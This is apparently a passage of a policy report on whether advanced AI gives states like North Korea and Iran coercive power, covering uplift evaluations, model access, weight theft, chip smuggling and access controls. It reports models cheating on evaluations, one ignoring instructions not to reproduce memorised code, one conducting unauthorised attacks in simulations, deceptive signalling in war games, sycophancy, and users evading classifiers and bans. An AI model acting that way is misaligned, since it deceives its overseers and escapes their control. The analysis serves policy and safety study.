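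Real attacks so far look more like the first case. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that, according to the NCSC, the AI tools in a recent wave of attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and gave attackers no ability that ordinary hackers lacked. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

Cyber results also go out of date quickly. AISI measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and estimates the longest tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered the doubling time to 4.7 months, and the new models that spring did better still. These figures are rough because only six of the test tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of those.

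High scores can also mislead because models sometimes cheat. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer by exploiting a fault in the test earns the same mark as one that solves the problem, unless somebody checks how it got the answer. Success by cheating would not carry over to an attack on a real power station, because there is no answer key to find.

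### Novices in a biology laboratory

The best experiment on biology did measure how much AI helps. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, one with access to AI models and the internet and the other with access only to the internet. Between June and August 2025, both groups attempted a series of real laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus.

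In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the whole sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. A difference of one person is very weak evidence about whether AI helps. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about a quarter of the time.

The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely. It is fair to conclude that AI gave most novices no large benefit, but not that it is no help with biology.

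The result is still a useful check on claims based on written tests. In December 2025 the British government announced in DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI systems were outperforming researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would otherwise have been beyond them. This is compatible with the trial's result, because a model may help with one procedure without getting a beginner through a whole series of them. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, and a person may not notice a mistake they would need to describe to the AI.

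### Why the trial says little about a state

A government that wanted a biological weapon would employ trained scientists. AI could be less useful to them than to novices, because they would be less likely to need help with basic procedures, or more useful, because they would ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. Tests on novices can't show which effect is larger.

The test would also have to measure a different outcome. Novices either finish or fail within a few weeks, but a state can repeat a failed experiment for years, so completion is a poor measure of what AI adds to its programme. It would matter more whether AI saved the scientists a year or helped them do something they would never have managed. An experiment could test whether AI saves time by randomly giving it to half of a group of specialists and timing their work on a harmless but equally difficult problem.

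The trial also used models from mid-2025. In cyber tests, it took less than a year for the best models to go from partly completing The Last Ones to solving Zero Energy. Their abilities in biology may not have improved as quickly, because an AI can attempt a network attack thousands of times but cannot make cells grow faster. Even so, a weak result for 2025 models is not good evidence that late-2026 models would help as little.

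The trial should reduce the fear that any untrained person with a 2025 chatbot could have made a virus, but it should hardly change anyone's estimate of what AI could do for an existing state weapons programme. This does not show that experts get a large uplift. State programmes matter more for coercion, because a government has to be able to keep up a threat and negotiate over it.

### Weapons and targeting

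Conventional weapons have had less of this kind of testing. When Anthropic discovers misuse, it judges uplift by how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of what someone did. It makes these judgements after the event, without a comparison group. With its September report, the company announced evaluations of weapons work and targeting, which could show more directly what its models contribute.

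For the Yemeni missile cell, the right comparison would be engineers who have the same hardware and experience but no AI. Giving the same task to people who had never built a rocket would measure how much AI helps novices, not experienced engineers. An evaluator could also run a model's guidance program in a simulator, but a program that performs perfectly there might still fail on a real rocket.

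Targeting is easier to test, because analysts can search the same images with and without AI and an evaluator can compare their speed and mistakes. Avoiding mistakes may matter more to a coercer than speed. A state that threatens to destroy a naval base and hits the hospital next to it shows that it can do harm, but it may also turn a limited dispute into a war. An evaluation that counted only the targets found would not measure that risk.

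### Persuasion

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, compared AI with champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The AI was more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the fundraisers at getting people to donate real money. A propaganda ministry already employs professionals, so a comparison with professionals is more relevant to a state than one with beginners.

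In an earlier AISI study in *Science* (2025), nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 AI models. Extra training for persuasion and better instructions increased the models' persuasiveness more than tailoring the arguments to each person did. This weakens the common idea that an AI's main advantage would be a detailed file on every voter. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, and inaccurate claims are a risk for a foreign government whose campaign might be exposed.

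People in an experiment have agreed to take part and usually pay attention. A government trying to influence another country has to find an audience first, and most of the influence operations Anthropic caught attracted little real engagement. A donation is also a small decision that one person can make alone. Even if a campaign won over many voters, ministers would also hear from their generals, allies and voters who had not changed their minds. Based on these experiments, AI could probably win some people over, but they don't show that it could win over enough to change a government's decision.

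### AI leaders in simulated nuclear crises

AI could also affect coercion by advising the leaders who make or receive threats. Research on this began with models playing the leaders. Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models run eight imaginary countries. All five sometimes escalated conflicts, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most extreme was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. These models are now very old, so the study is better evidence of a problem in 2024 than of how current systems behave.

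In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models reasoned about what the other side believed, and sometimes signalled one intention while planning something else. In about 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, but all-out nuclear attack was rare.

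Payne's findings are discouraging for anyone who hopes to use AI to coerce an opponent. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. When both sides' threats were highly credible, the conflict sped up. Compellence depends on a target that is willing to back down at some point, but no model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even under severe pressure, although some reduced the level of violence.

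The 95% is not a forecast, because the models were playing a game in which no one could die, and there were no human players in the same games for comparison. A human leader might also have used nuclear weapons in a scenario built around nuclear confrontation. But the models' refusal to accommodate seems more informative than the nuclear strikes, since it occurred in every game and with all three models.

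### Whether AI advice would help a coercer

A model used as an adviser differs from one used as a player because a leader can reject its advice. The model might generate five ways to demand sanctions relief and predict that four of them would probably lead to war. This could help a cautious leader choose a demand the target can accept.

A leader who has already decided to be aggressive may get much worse help from AI. Models are prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and AISI has found that the degree of sycophancy depends on how people phrase their requests. A ruler might get a confident plan by asking for the best way to make an enemy surrender, but a warning by asking what could go wrong. Officials in a dictatorship already have reasons to avoid giving bad news, and a sycophantic model would make the problem worse.

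The simulations give more evidence of escalation than of successful coercion, but that evidence is weak. To learn whether AI makes human leaders more reckless, researchers would need to run the same crisis with experienced officials, give only some of them an AI adviser, and count both the concessions each group won and the wars it started. If the group with AI advisers won more concessions and started more wars, that would support both the fear that AI makes coercion more effective and the fear that it makes leaders more reckless.

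### From a successful attack to a concession

Tests of attacks measure whether an attack can do harm, but a government deciding whether to yield has to consider much more. Suppose a state threatens to do $10 billion of damage to its neighbour's banks. The neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance of an attack if it refuses and a 5% chance even if it complies. If one in five such attacks succeeds, complying reduces the chance of damage from 2% to 1%, so the neighbour would give up at most $100 million.

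Twelve successes in 12 runs do not prove that an attack is certain to work, but suppose AI made it certain. The limit would rise fivefold to $500 million, which is still only a twentieth of the damage. If the neighbour also became sure that it would be safe after complying, the limit would double to $1 billion, even with no improvement in the weapon. Cyber ranges and laboratory trials do not measure that kind of trust.

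The survey in which Americans considered demands from an imaginary China came closer because it measured willingness to comply. A similar experiment could vary whether the threatening state has a powerful AI system, what proof it offers and whether it has kept its promises before, but the participants would still have nothing at stake.

Published test results might themselves affect coercion. A state normally struggles to prove it has a cyber weapon without showing the target what to repair. If a British government institute has already announced that a certain model can take over a hardened network, a state that convincingly shows it has that model needs to reveal much less. But the same announcement led the NCSC to tell every organisation to fix known weaknesses within hours. Any other holder of the model could also make the same threat. The state would also need the model to stop when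 told to, and AISI has found GPT-6 Astra carrying out unauthorised attacks in simulations. A target that knew this would have less reason to believe that giving in would end the danger.

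## What it takes to obtain, run and train advanced AI

The models that took over AISI's hardest test network run on OpenAI's servers, so North Korea and Iran can't download them. Getting a comparable model costs anywhere from a few dollars to billions of dollars, depending on the method.

### Using someone else's service

A state can use a leading model without owning any chips by opening an account under a false name. One long attempt to attack a simulated company network with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Both states already use such services. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that North Korean hackers who pose as recruiters used Gemini to look up defence companies and their technical jobs and salaries.

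The provider can close the account, but the user may be able to switch to another service. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* reports a case from the security company TrendAI in which a hacker's American AI service stopped working reliably and the hacker switched to a Chinese one. TrendAI couldn't identify the group involved, so the case shows only that switching is easy. Criminal resellers offer less protection from account closures than they appear to. Google found that one of them, Xanthorox, advertised its own model but secretly relied on commercial ones, so its customers could still lose access when the companies providing those models noticed.

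A rented model is a poor basis for a long public threat, because once a state announces that it will attack until sanctions end, every provider has a strong reason to find its accounts and close them. Even then, the state would keep any tools it had already built.

### Downloading and running a model

An open-weight model is free to download, and one with a trillion weights can run on a single server that costs a few hundred thousand dollars. To fit it on that server, the state must store each weight in half a byte and accept a small loss of accuracy. The weights then fill 500 GB, and the extra numbers needed to decode them bring the total to roughly 525 GB. A server with eight AI chips, each with 80 GB of memory, holds 640 GB, which leaves about 115 GB for the text the model is working on.

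AISI allows 100 million tokens, or fragments of words, for each attempt at its simulated company network. A server processing 2,000 tokens a second would take about 14 hours per attempt. To attack 1,000 such networks once each in a month, a state would need about 20 of these servers, with 160 chips in total.

North Korea reportedly has older server processors and consumer graphics cards, though Kim doesn't say how many. If each card has 24 GB of memory, about 27 would match the server's memory, but they would run the model more slowly because they exchange data over slower connections. Smaller models need less memory. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

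Iran has built much of its AI infrastructure on open-source and locally designed models that run on closed networks, according to analysts in the Financial Times' *How Iran’s military harnesses ChatGPT*. It is also experimenting with a national AI platform that should keep working if the country disconnects from the global internet. Closed networks make it hard for outsiders to count Iran's chips, but it would be surprising if either government couldn't find a single server.

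Kimsuky, a North Korean group, has software for running models on its own machines. Kim cites an October report in which Microsoft said that two more North Korean groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, had used the freely available hacking agent ARTEX in attacks. An agent like this still needs a model, which can be downloaded.

### How far open models lag behind

The best open-weight models usually match closed models from several months earlier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the gap in May 2026 at four months, using an index that combines many tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found a longer gap for one leading Chinese model.

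| Date | Evaluator | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | AISI | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The October figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and is for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI thought the gap in hacking had narrowed since 2025. Epoch's newer figure shows no further narrowing, but the two organisations use different tests, so it isn't evidence that the gap has widened.

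A model's general ability can be a poor predictor of its hacking ability. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text in one well-known comparison. A week later, CAISI (2026) and AISI published a joint test of its hacking ability. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the strongest models did so for about 20.

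GLM-5.3 came closer to the leading models within weeks. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls because it thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open weights, but Irregular also called GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model it had tested.

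Irregular's results were less dramatic. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code memorized during training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Memorization would help much less against private software outside the model's training data, such as a bank's own payment system.

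### What a lag means for a threat

When attackers' models lag behind defenders' models, defenders have time to find and repair flaws before attackers can find them. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) estimate this head start at about five months.

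The value of the head start depends on how fast each organisation repairs its known flaws. Suppose a bank repairs 20% of its remaining known flaws every month. After four months 41% are left, and after seven months 21%. A hospital that repairs only 2% a month still has 92% after four months and 87% after seven. The three extra months roughly halve the bank's exposure but hardly change the hospital's, so a state with an older model would do better to threaten the hospital.

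Software fixes can also help attackers when developers publish them before users receive the update, because anyone can study a fix to learn what was wrong. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes in the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers don't need the best model for this, because the defenders have already done the hard part, which is finding the flaw.

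Defenders can use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used an earlier GLM model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The critic seems right about hospitals, but a company that updates its customers' software automatically can do much of what the chief executive describes.

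A lag also makes the coercing state less sure that it can carry out its threat. Its older model may find a flaw that the target repaired months ago, and the state might discover this only when the attack fails. A leader who knows this has more reason to attack quietly and see what works than to announce a demand first.

### Distilling a closed model

To distil a closed model, a developer needs its answers to many questions. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and Google detected it while it was happening. Google traced the distillation attempts it saw to private businesses and researchers around the world, not to the government hackers it tracks.

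Collecting another model's answers for distillation is cheap. At 4,000 tokens an answer and a hypothetical price of $25 per million tokens, 100,000 answers cost $10,000. But they contain only 400 million tokens, far fewer than the trillions used in a large model's main training. The developer must therefore start with a model that is already good and use distillation to add particular skills.

Distillation may not copy the skills a coercer wants. The Decoder suggests that it may explain why Kimi K3 trails the American models at hacking. This is plausible if the closed models refuse to demonstrate attacks, because the copy then has few examples to learn from. However, a distilled model can surpass its teacher with further training.

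North Korea or Iran would gain little from distilling models themselves while Chinese companies publish strong ones for free. Distillation would make more sense for a narrow purpose that no open model serves well.

### Stealing the weights

Theft is the only way an isolated state could get an exact copy of the best closed model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security by the attackers each should withstand. The first level should stop amateurs, the second professional hackers pursuing easy opportunities, and the third criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth should withstand ordinary operations by the leading cyber powers, and the fifth their highest-priority operations.

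North Korea's record against cryptocurrency exchanges suggests that a developer who wanted to keep it out would need at least the third level and probably the fourth. But weights take longer to steal than cryptocurrency. A thief can move billions of dollars in a few short transactions, whereas copying 525 GB of weights over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 70 minutes. If the developer limits the server's outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the copying takes about seven weeks, which gives its security team far longer to notice.

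A state may be able to obtain advanced AI more quickly through an employee. TrendAI's researchers say North Korea's fake remote workers have increasingly applied to AI companies. 38 North describes one who used a language model to answer questions in an interview with an AI-focused organisation. On the same day, about 20 other companies with jobs in AI development showed interest in him. Most companies that work with AI have no leading model to steal, and a well-run developer denies most of its staff access to its model weights. The workers could still learn useful methods or gain access to a supplier.

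In 2025, Google saw no direct attacks on leading models by the government hackers it tracks. There is no public evidence that North Korea or Iran has stolen the weights of such a model, but a state that had done so would want to keep it secret.

A stolen model would at first match the best models available. Six months later it would be six months behind, and the state that stole it would have to steal a newer one or improve the copy itself.

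### Help from Russia or China

Most of the known foreign help to North Korea is military. Kim cites international sanctions monitors who concluded that Russia had supplied it with air defence systems and electronic warfare equipment since November 2024. According to another report, North Koreans might learn to mass-produce long-range drones at a Russian factory. Help from China comes mainly through joint research and exchanges of researchers. None of this involves transferring a leading model or a large stock of chips.

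Chinese companies already give away the weights of some of their best models, so Beijing would help North Korea more by supplying hardware, engineers or time in a Chinese data centre. With these, North Korea could run many copies of a model or adapt one to its own weapons.

The lender could withdraw such help. China could switch off a data centre it had lent to North Korea, and might do so if a North Korean threat endangered Chinese trade. A state that threatens the world with borrowed equipment also has to persuade its targets that the lender will let it carry out the threat.

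### Training a model at home

Training takes vastly more hardware than running. The number of chips needed is the total number of operations divided by what one chip can usefully do during the training period. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, on chips that deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the calculation is:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 160,000 chips

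Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though it labels the figure speculative. The table applies the same assumptions to other models, along with an assumed 1.4 kilowatts of electricity per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

| Task | Operations | Chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run one trillion-weight model | – | 8 | 11 kW |
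| Attack 1,000 simulated networks in a month | – | 160 | 220 kW |
| Train DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,400 | 1.9 MW |
| Train Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,900 | 2.6 MW |
| Train GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,800 | 9.5 MW |
| Train Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 225 MW |

The hardware North Korea is known to have is nowhere near the amount in the last row. If each of its consumer cards did a tenth of the useful work of a modern AI chip, it would need 1.6 million of them to reach that amount, and connecting so many would waste much of their computing power. Less is known about Iran's hardware, but 160,000 modern chips would require a very large supply network and a data centre visible to satellites.

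Money may not be the obstacle for North Korea. At $30,000 each, 160,000 chips cost $4.8 billion, slightly less than the $5.1 billion still missing from Binance. But North Korea would have to find a willing seller, move the chips into the country despite export rules, and power them, all without being stopped.

Catching up with an older model takes much less compute. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores about the same as Grok 4 on Epoch's index with roughly one eighty-sixth of the estimated training compute. A secret cluster of 1,900 modern chips is far more plausible than one of 160,000.

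The 1,900 chips would cover only the final training run. Moonshot's engineers also went through experiments and failed attempts, and needed large amounts of cleaned data and experience from earlier models. North Korea is short of data and electricity as well as chips. Its hackers have usually preferred to adapt other people's software, and 38 North describes them as choosing the easiest path over original development. On that record, Research Center 227 is more likely to modify a Chinese model than to build a rival to it.

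A domestically trained model would mainly give a state independence. Nobody abroad could withdraw it, and the state's engineers would understand it better than a model downloaded from abroad. But Iran or North Korea would spend a great deal on training one and probably end up with a weaker model than one available for free.

### What a model can't supply

A state also needs people who know what to ask a model and can recognise a wrong answer. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack on Chrome. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of running the model, and cost $20.40. That is alarmingly cheap, but the 20 minutes came from security researchers who chose the flaws and knew what a successful attack looked like.

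Whoever runs a model also has to keep it under control. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, and it repeatedly did so anyway to reach correct answers. A general who tells a model to enter a power company's network and wait for orders needs it to follow instructions more reliably. A large developer can retrain a model that doesn't follow instructions, but a small team that has downloaded it may not know how.

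An attacker also needs information about the target. A model's training data may cover how water pumps usually work but not which pump supplies a particular hospital, or whether engineers can run it by hand. Spies, stolen documents and patient searches can provide some of this information. North Korea and Iran are better equipped to gather it than to build models.

Finally, the state needs a way to inflict the harm. Its hackers have to get into the network, its missile program has to have missiles, and if it has a design for a dangerous microbe, it needs a laboratory and a way to spread it. A downloaded model is therefore more useful to a state that already has weapons and hackers than to one that has neither. North Korea and Iran could both use a modest model to support threats they can already make.

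## How well access controls work on a dual-use technology

Outsiders who want to keep advanced AI from a hostile state must avoid blocking the chemists, engineers and security teams who need the same models for ordinary work.

### One request, two purposes

A virologist designing a vaccine and someone trying to make a virus more dangerous might ask an AI model the same question about how the virus escapes the immune system, and the answer could help either of them. Because the wording of a dual-use request like this doesn't establish its purpose, access controls have to rely on judgements about the user, the content or the context. Any of these judgements can block legitimate work or allow misuse.

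Judging the user means trusting people from some countries or institutions more than others. This shuts out an honest medical researcher in Tehran and lets in a respected scientist who secretly works for a weapons programme. Some scientists don't know what their work is for. In its September 2026 note on dual use, Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Asking those researchers about their intentions would not have revealed the weapons work, even if they answered honestly.

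Access controls that judge content block certain subjects, which stops vaccine work on those subjects and misses projects whose individual steps look routine. For example, Anthropic found a Russian procurement manager using Claude to buy goods that were probably for government and defence customers, and each price request and supplier search looked ordinary.

Judging the context means looking at facts such as who is paying for the research. One grant application described altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that might help it spread. The scientists seemed to be civilians, but they planned to work at a military research institute, which added to Anthropic's suspicions. That was reasonable, although armies also develop vaccines for their soldiers. Using context requires the provider to keep and read its customers' records, which a hospital may have good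 reasons not to allow.

### Why filters stop so many harmless requests

AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for forbidden material. If very few users are dangerous, most of the people an accurate classifier blocks will still be innocent.

Suppose a service receives 1 million biology requests a day, 100 of them from people working on weapons. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. A stricter classifier that catches 99% but wrongly blocks 5% would stop four more harmful requests and about 40,000 more harmless ones.

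Persistence also helps the attacker. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 40% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, though, because a classifier that blocks a request may also block reworded versions of it, and a string of refusals can draw attention to the account.

Anthropic aims its biology classifier at the fairly narrow danger of novices making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The classifier therefore let through most of the work in two cases of research on toxins, which can also lead to painkillers and other medicines. In one of them, a researcher on a national programme told Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier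 didn't block this work because the project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone keep a virus dangerous.

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer AI's most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Such programmes would probably work better than guessing a user's intentions from the text of a request. But they would also favour scientists at rich, well-known institutions, who can prove their credentials more easily than a researcher at a small university in a poor country.

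### The main controls

The controls on AI differ in whether they stop a determined state or only slow it down.

| Control | What it can stop | What it only delays | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional blocks and identity checks | Casual users in blocked countries | Groups that return through intermediaries | Iranian doctors and dissidents lose the service, and others must prove who they are |
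| Refusals and classifiers | Openly harmful requests to that model | Users who can switch to another model | Researchers in nearby fields get refusals |
| Account bans | The current operation on one service | The group's return | Innocent customers may lose their accounts |
| Staged release | Copying by strangers with false accounts | Rivals building an equally good model | Defenders outside the chosen group have to wait |
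| Limits on open weights | New downloads, if all leading developers comply | Access through a developer that doesn't comply | Researchers and companies can't run the model privately |
| Chip export rules | Very large clusters in isolated states | Small purchases from smugglers | Honest buyers face checks and delays |

### What happened after the bans

When Anthropic investigated the chikungunya application in May 2026, it traced the request to a reseller's platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic's classifier had blocked the requests, but its regional block had not kept the platform out. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and informed governments and other AI companies.

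The operator regained access within days and was developing the platform again within weeks. Claude wrote much of the code that sent forbidden biology questions to more permissive models. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results. The access controls failed, but this is not a known weapons project, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm.

A ban's effect depends on how quickly the company detects a group and how quickly the group returns. If a group works for 30 days before each ban and needs three days to return, it has access about 91% of the time. Detecting it in three days would reduce that to 50%. Either ban would hardly affect a thief who needs access for one afternoon, but a state preparing a long campaign would lose a good deal of work.

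Identity checks could make it harder for banned users to return. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when an account looks suspicious, and bans users who fail to provide it. But a check only establishes who owns an account, so someone else may still be using it. One criminal hacker worked for about three weeks using access stolen from a company. People hiding from their own government also have good reasons not to hand over a passport.

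Companies trying to copy Claude have been even more persistent. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. It says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and outsiders can't check the count, but the behaviour is much like the reseller's.

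Safeguards sometimes had more effect than bans. Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's top model. Similarly, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu could get help only from two of Anthropic's weakest models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks, but Anthropic thinks the help was mostly clerical.

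Users who were refused usually continued their projects with the next best model, so a refusal's value depended on how much worse that model was. The bird flu researcher seems to have lost a lot, but the reseller's customers could fall back on a competitor's model. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones, which makes refusals even less of an obstacle. Access controls also can't take back what users already have, such as the offline simulator that the missile cell in Yemen built before its ban.

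Anthropic's cases can't show how many people gave up at the first block, because someone who gives up leaves little to investigate. They do give some idea of how much legitimate work would stop if everyone were blocked. In a 30-day sweep of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science.

### Holding back the strongest models

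A company can also keep its strongest model from the public for a while, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra would go first to a limited set of organisations, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

Staged release seems to work against distillation, which requires collecting a model's answers and is therefore hard to do without access. Anthropic has caught seven Chinese laboratories copying its generally available models since February but has seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. Other companies can still catch up, though. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's browser tests within months. A small hospital outside the chosen group also has to wait for protection that a large software company already has.

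Open weights are harder to control. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 by two weeks, but people could still download the model after that. A ban that applied only to American developers would leave Chinese companies free to publish. Even a worldwide ban would not affect existing copies, so it would have to take effect before a dangerous model was published.

### Chip smuggling

The US government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but many get there anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 by the end of 2025. The median estimate, which allows for undetected smuggling, is 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

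An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, was lower but covered only 2024. Its median was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Both estimates are so uncertain because they extrapolate from known smuggling.

*Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, though countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

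Prosecutors have caught some of the alleged smugglers. Fortune (2026) describes a Florida case in which 400 Nvidia A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, while American authorities stopped two other shipments. In March 2026 prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server company Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme.

None of these figures measures smuggling to North Korea or Iran, but they help show how many chips would have to leak for different purposes. If smugglers had passed on 0.3% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that reached China to North Korea, it would have 1,980, slightly more than the roughly 1,900 needed for the final training run of Kimi K2.5. The 160,000 needed for Grok 4 would be nearly a quarter of China's total. Running a trillion-weight model takes eight chips with 80 GB of memory each, so the 400 in the Florida case could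 fill 50 eight-chip servers if they were that version.

Export rules can keep an isolated state from training a leading model but probably not from running one. The smuggling figures don't prove that the rules have failed against China, since nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the rules.

### "Superintelligence Strategy" and the threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* combines access controls with the threat of attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium. Developers would protect their models' weights and check their customers, and nobody would publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. The paper's "rogue actors" include small pariah states as well as terrorists, which leaves open who may decide which actors should be denied access.

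The threat of attack is meant to deter larger powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state's AI project seems likely to give it overwhelming power, its rivals threaten to sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and eventually to bombing data centres. The paper's main example of a project worth stopping is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human help.

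Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would do little to stop a North Korean operator with a rented account, because there is no large project to sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on denying such states access to the technology, and it acknowledges that a clear set of threats loses much of its value if rogue regimes acquire large stocks of chips.

Critics doubt that MAIM would work even between the United States and China. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that recursion makes a poor red line because companies automate research gradually. A state could keep taking small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts this gradual progress with a nuclear attack, which is an obvious trigger for retaliation.

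Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. They point out that no one has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody knows exactly how much damage would trigger a military response. The comparison only partly answers the objection, because a national blackout would be obvious to everyone, while a foreign government might not notice that the AI systems in a data centre had stopped needing human researchers.

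Another objection is that the threat gives its target little reason to stop. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged. In the inequality C < (p − q)H, this makes C equal to H. Compliance would then be worthwhile only if p − q were greater than 1, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The threat can work only if it includes harm beyond the loss of the project.

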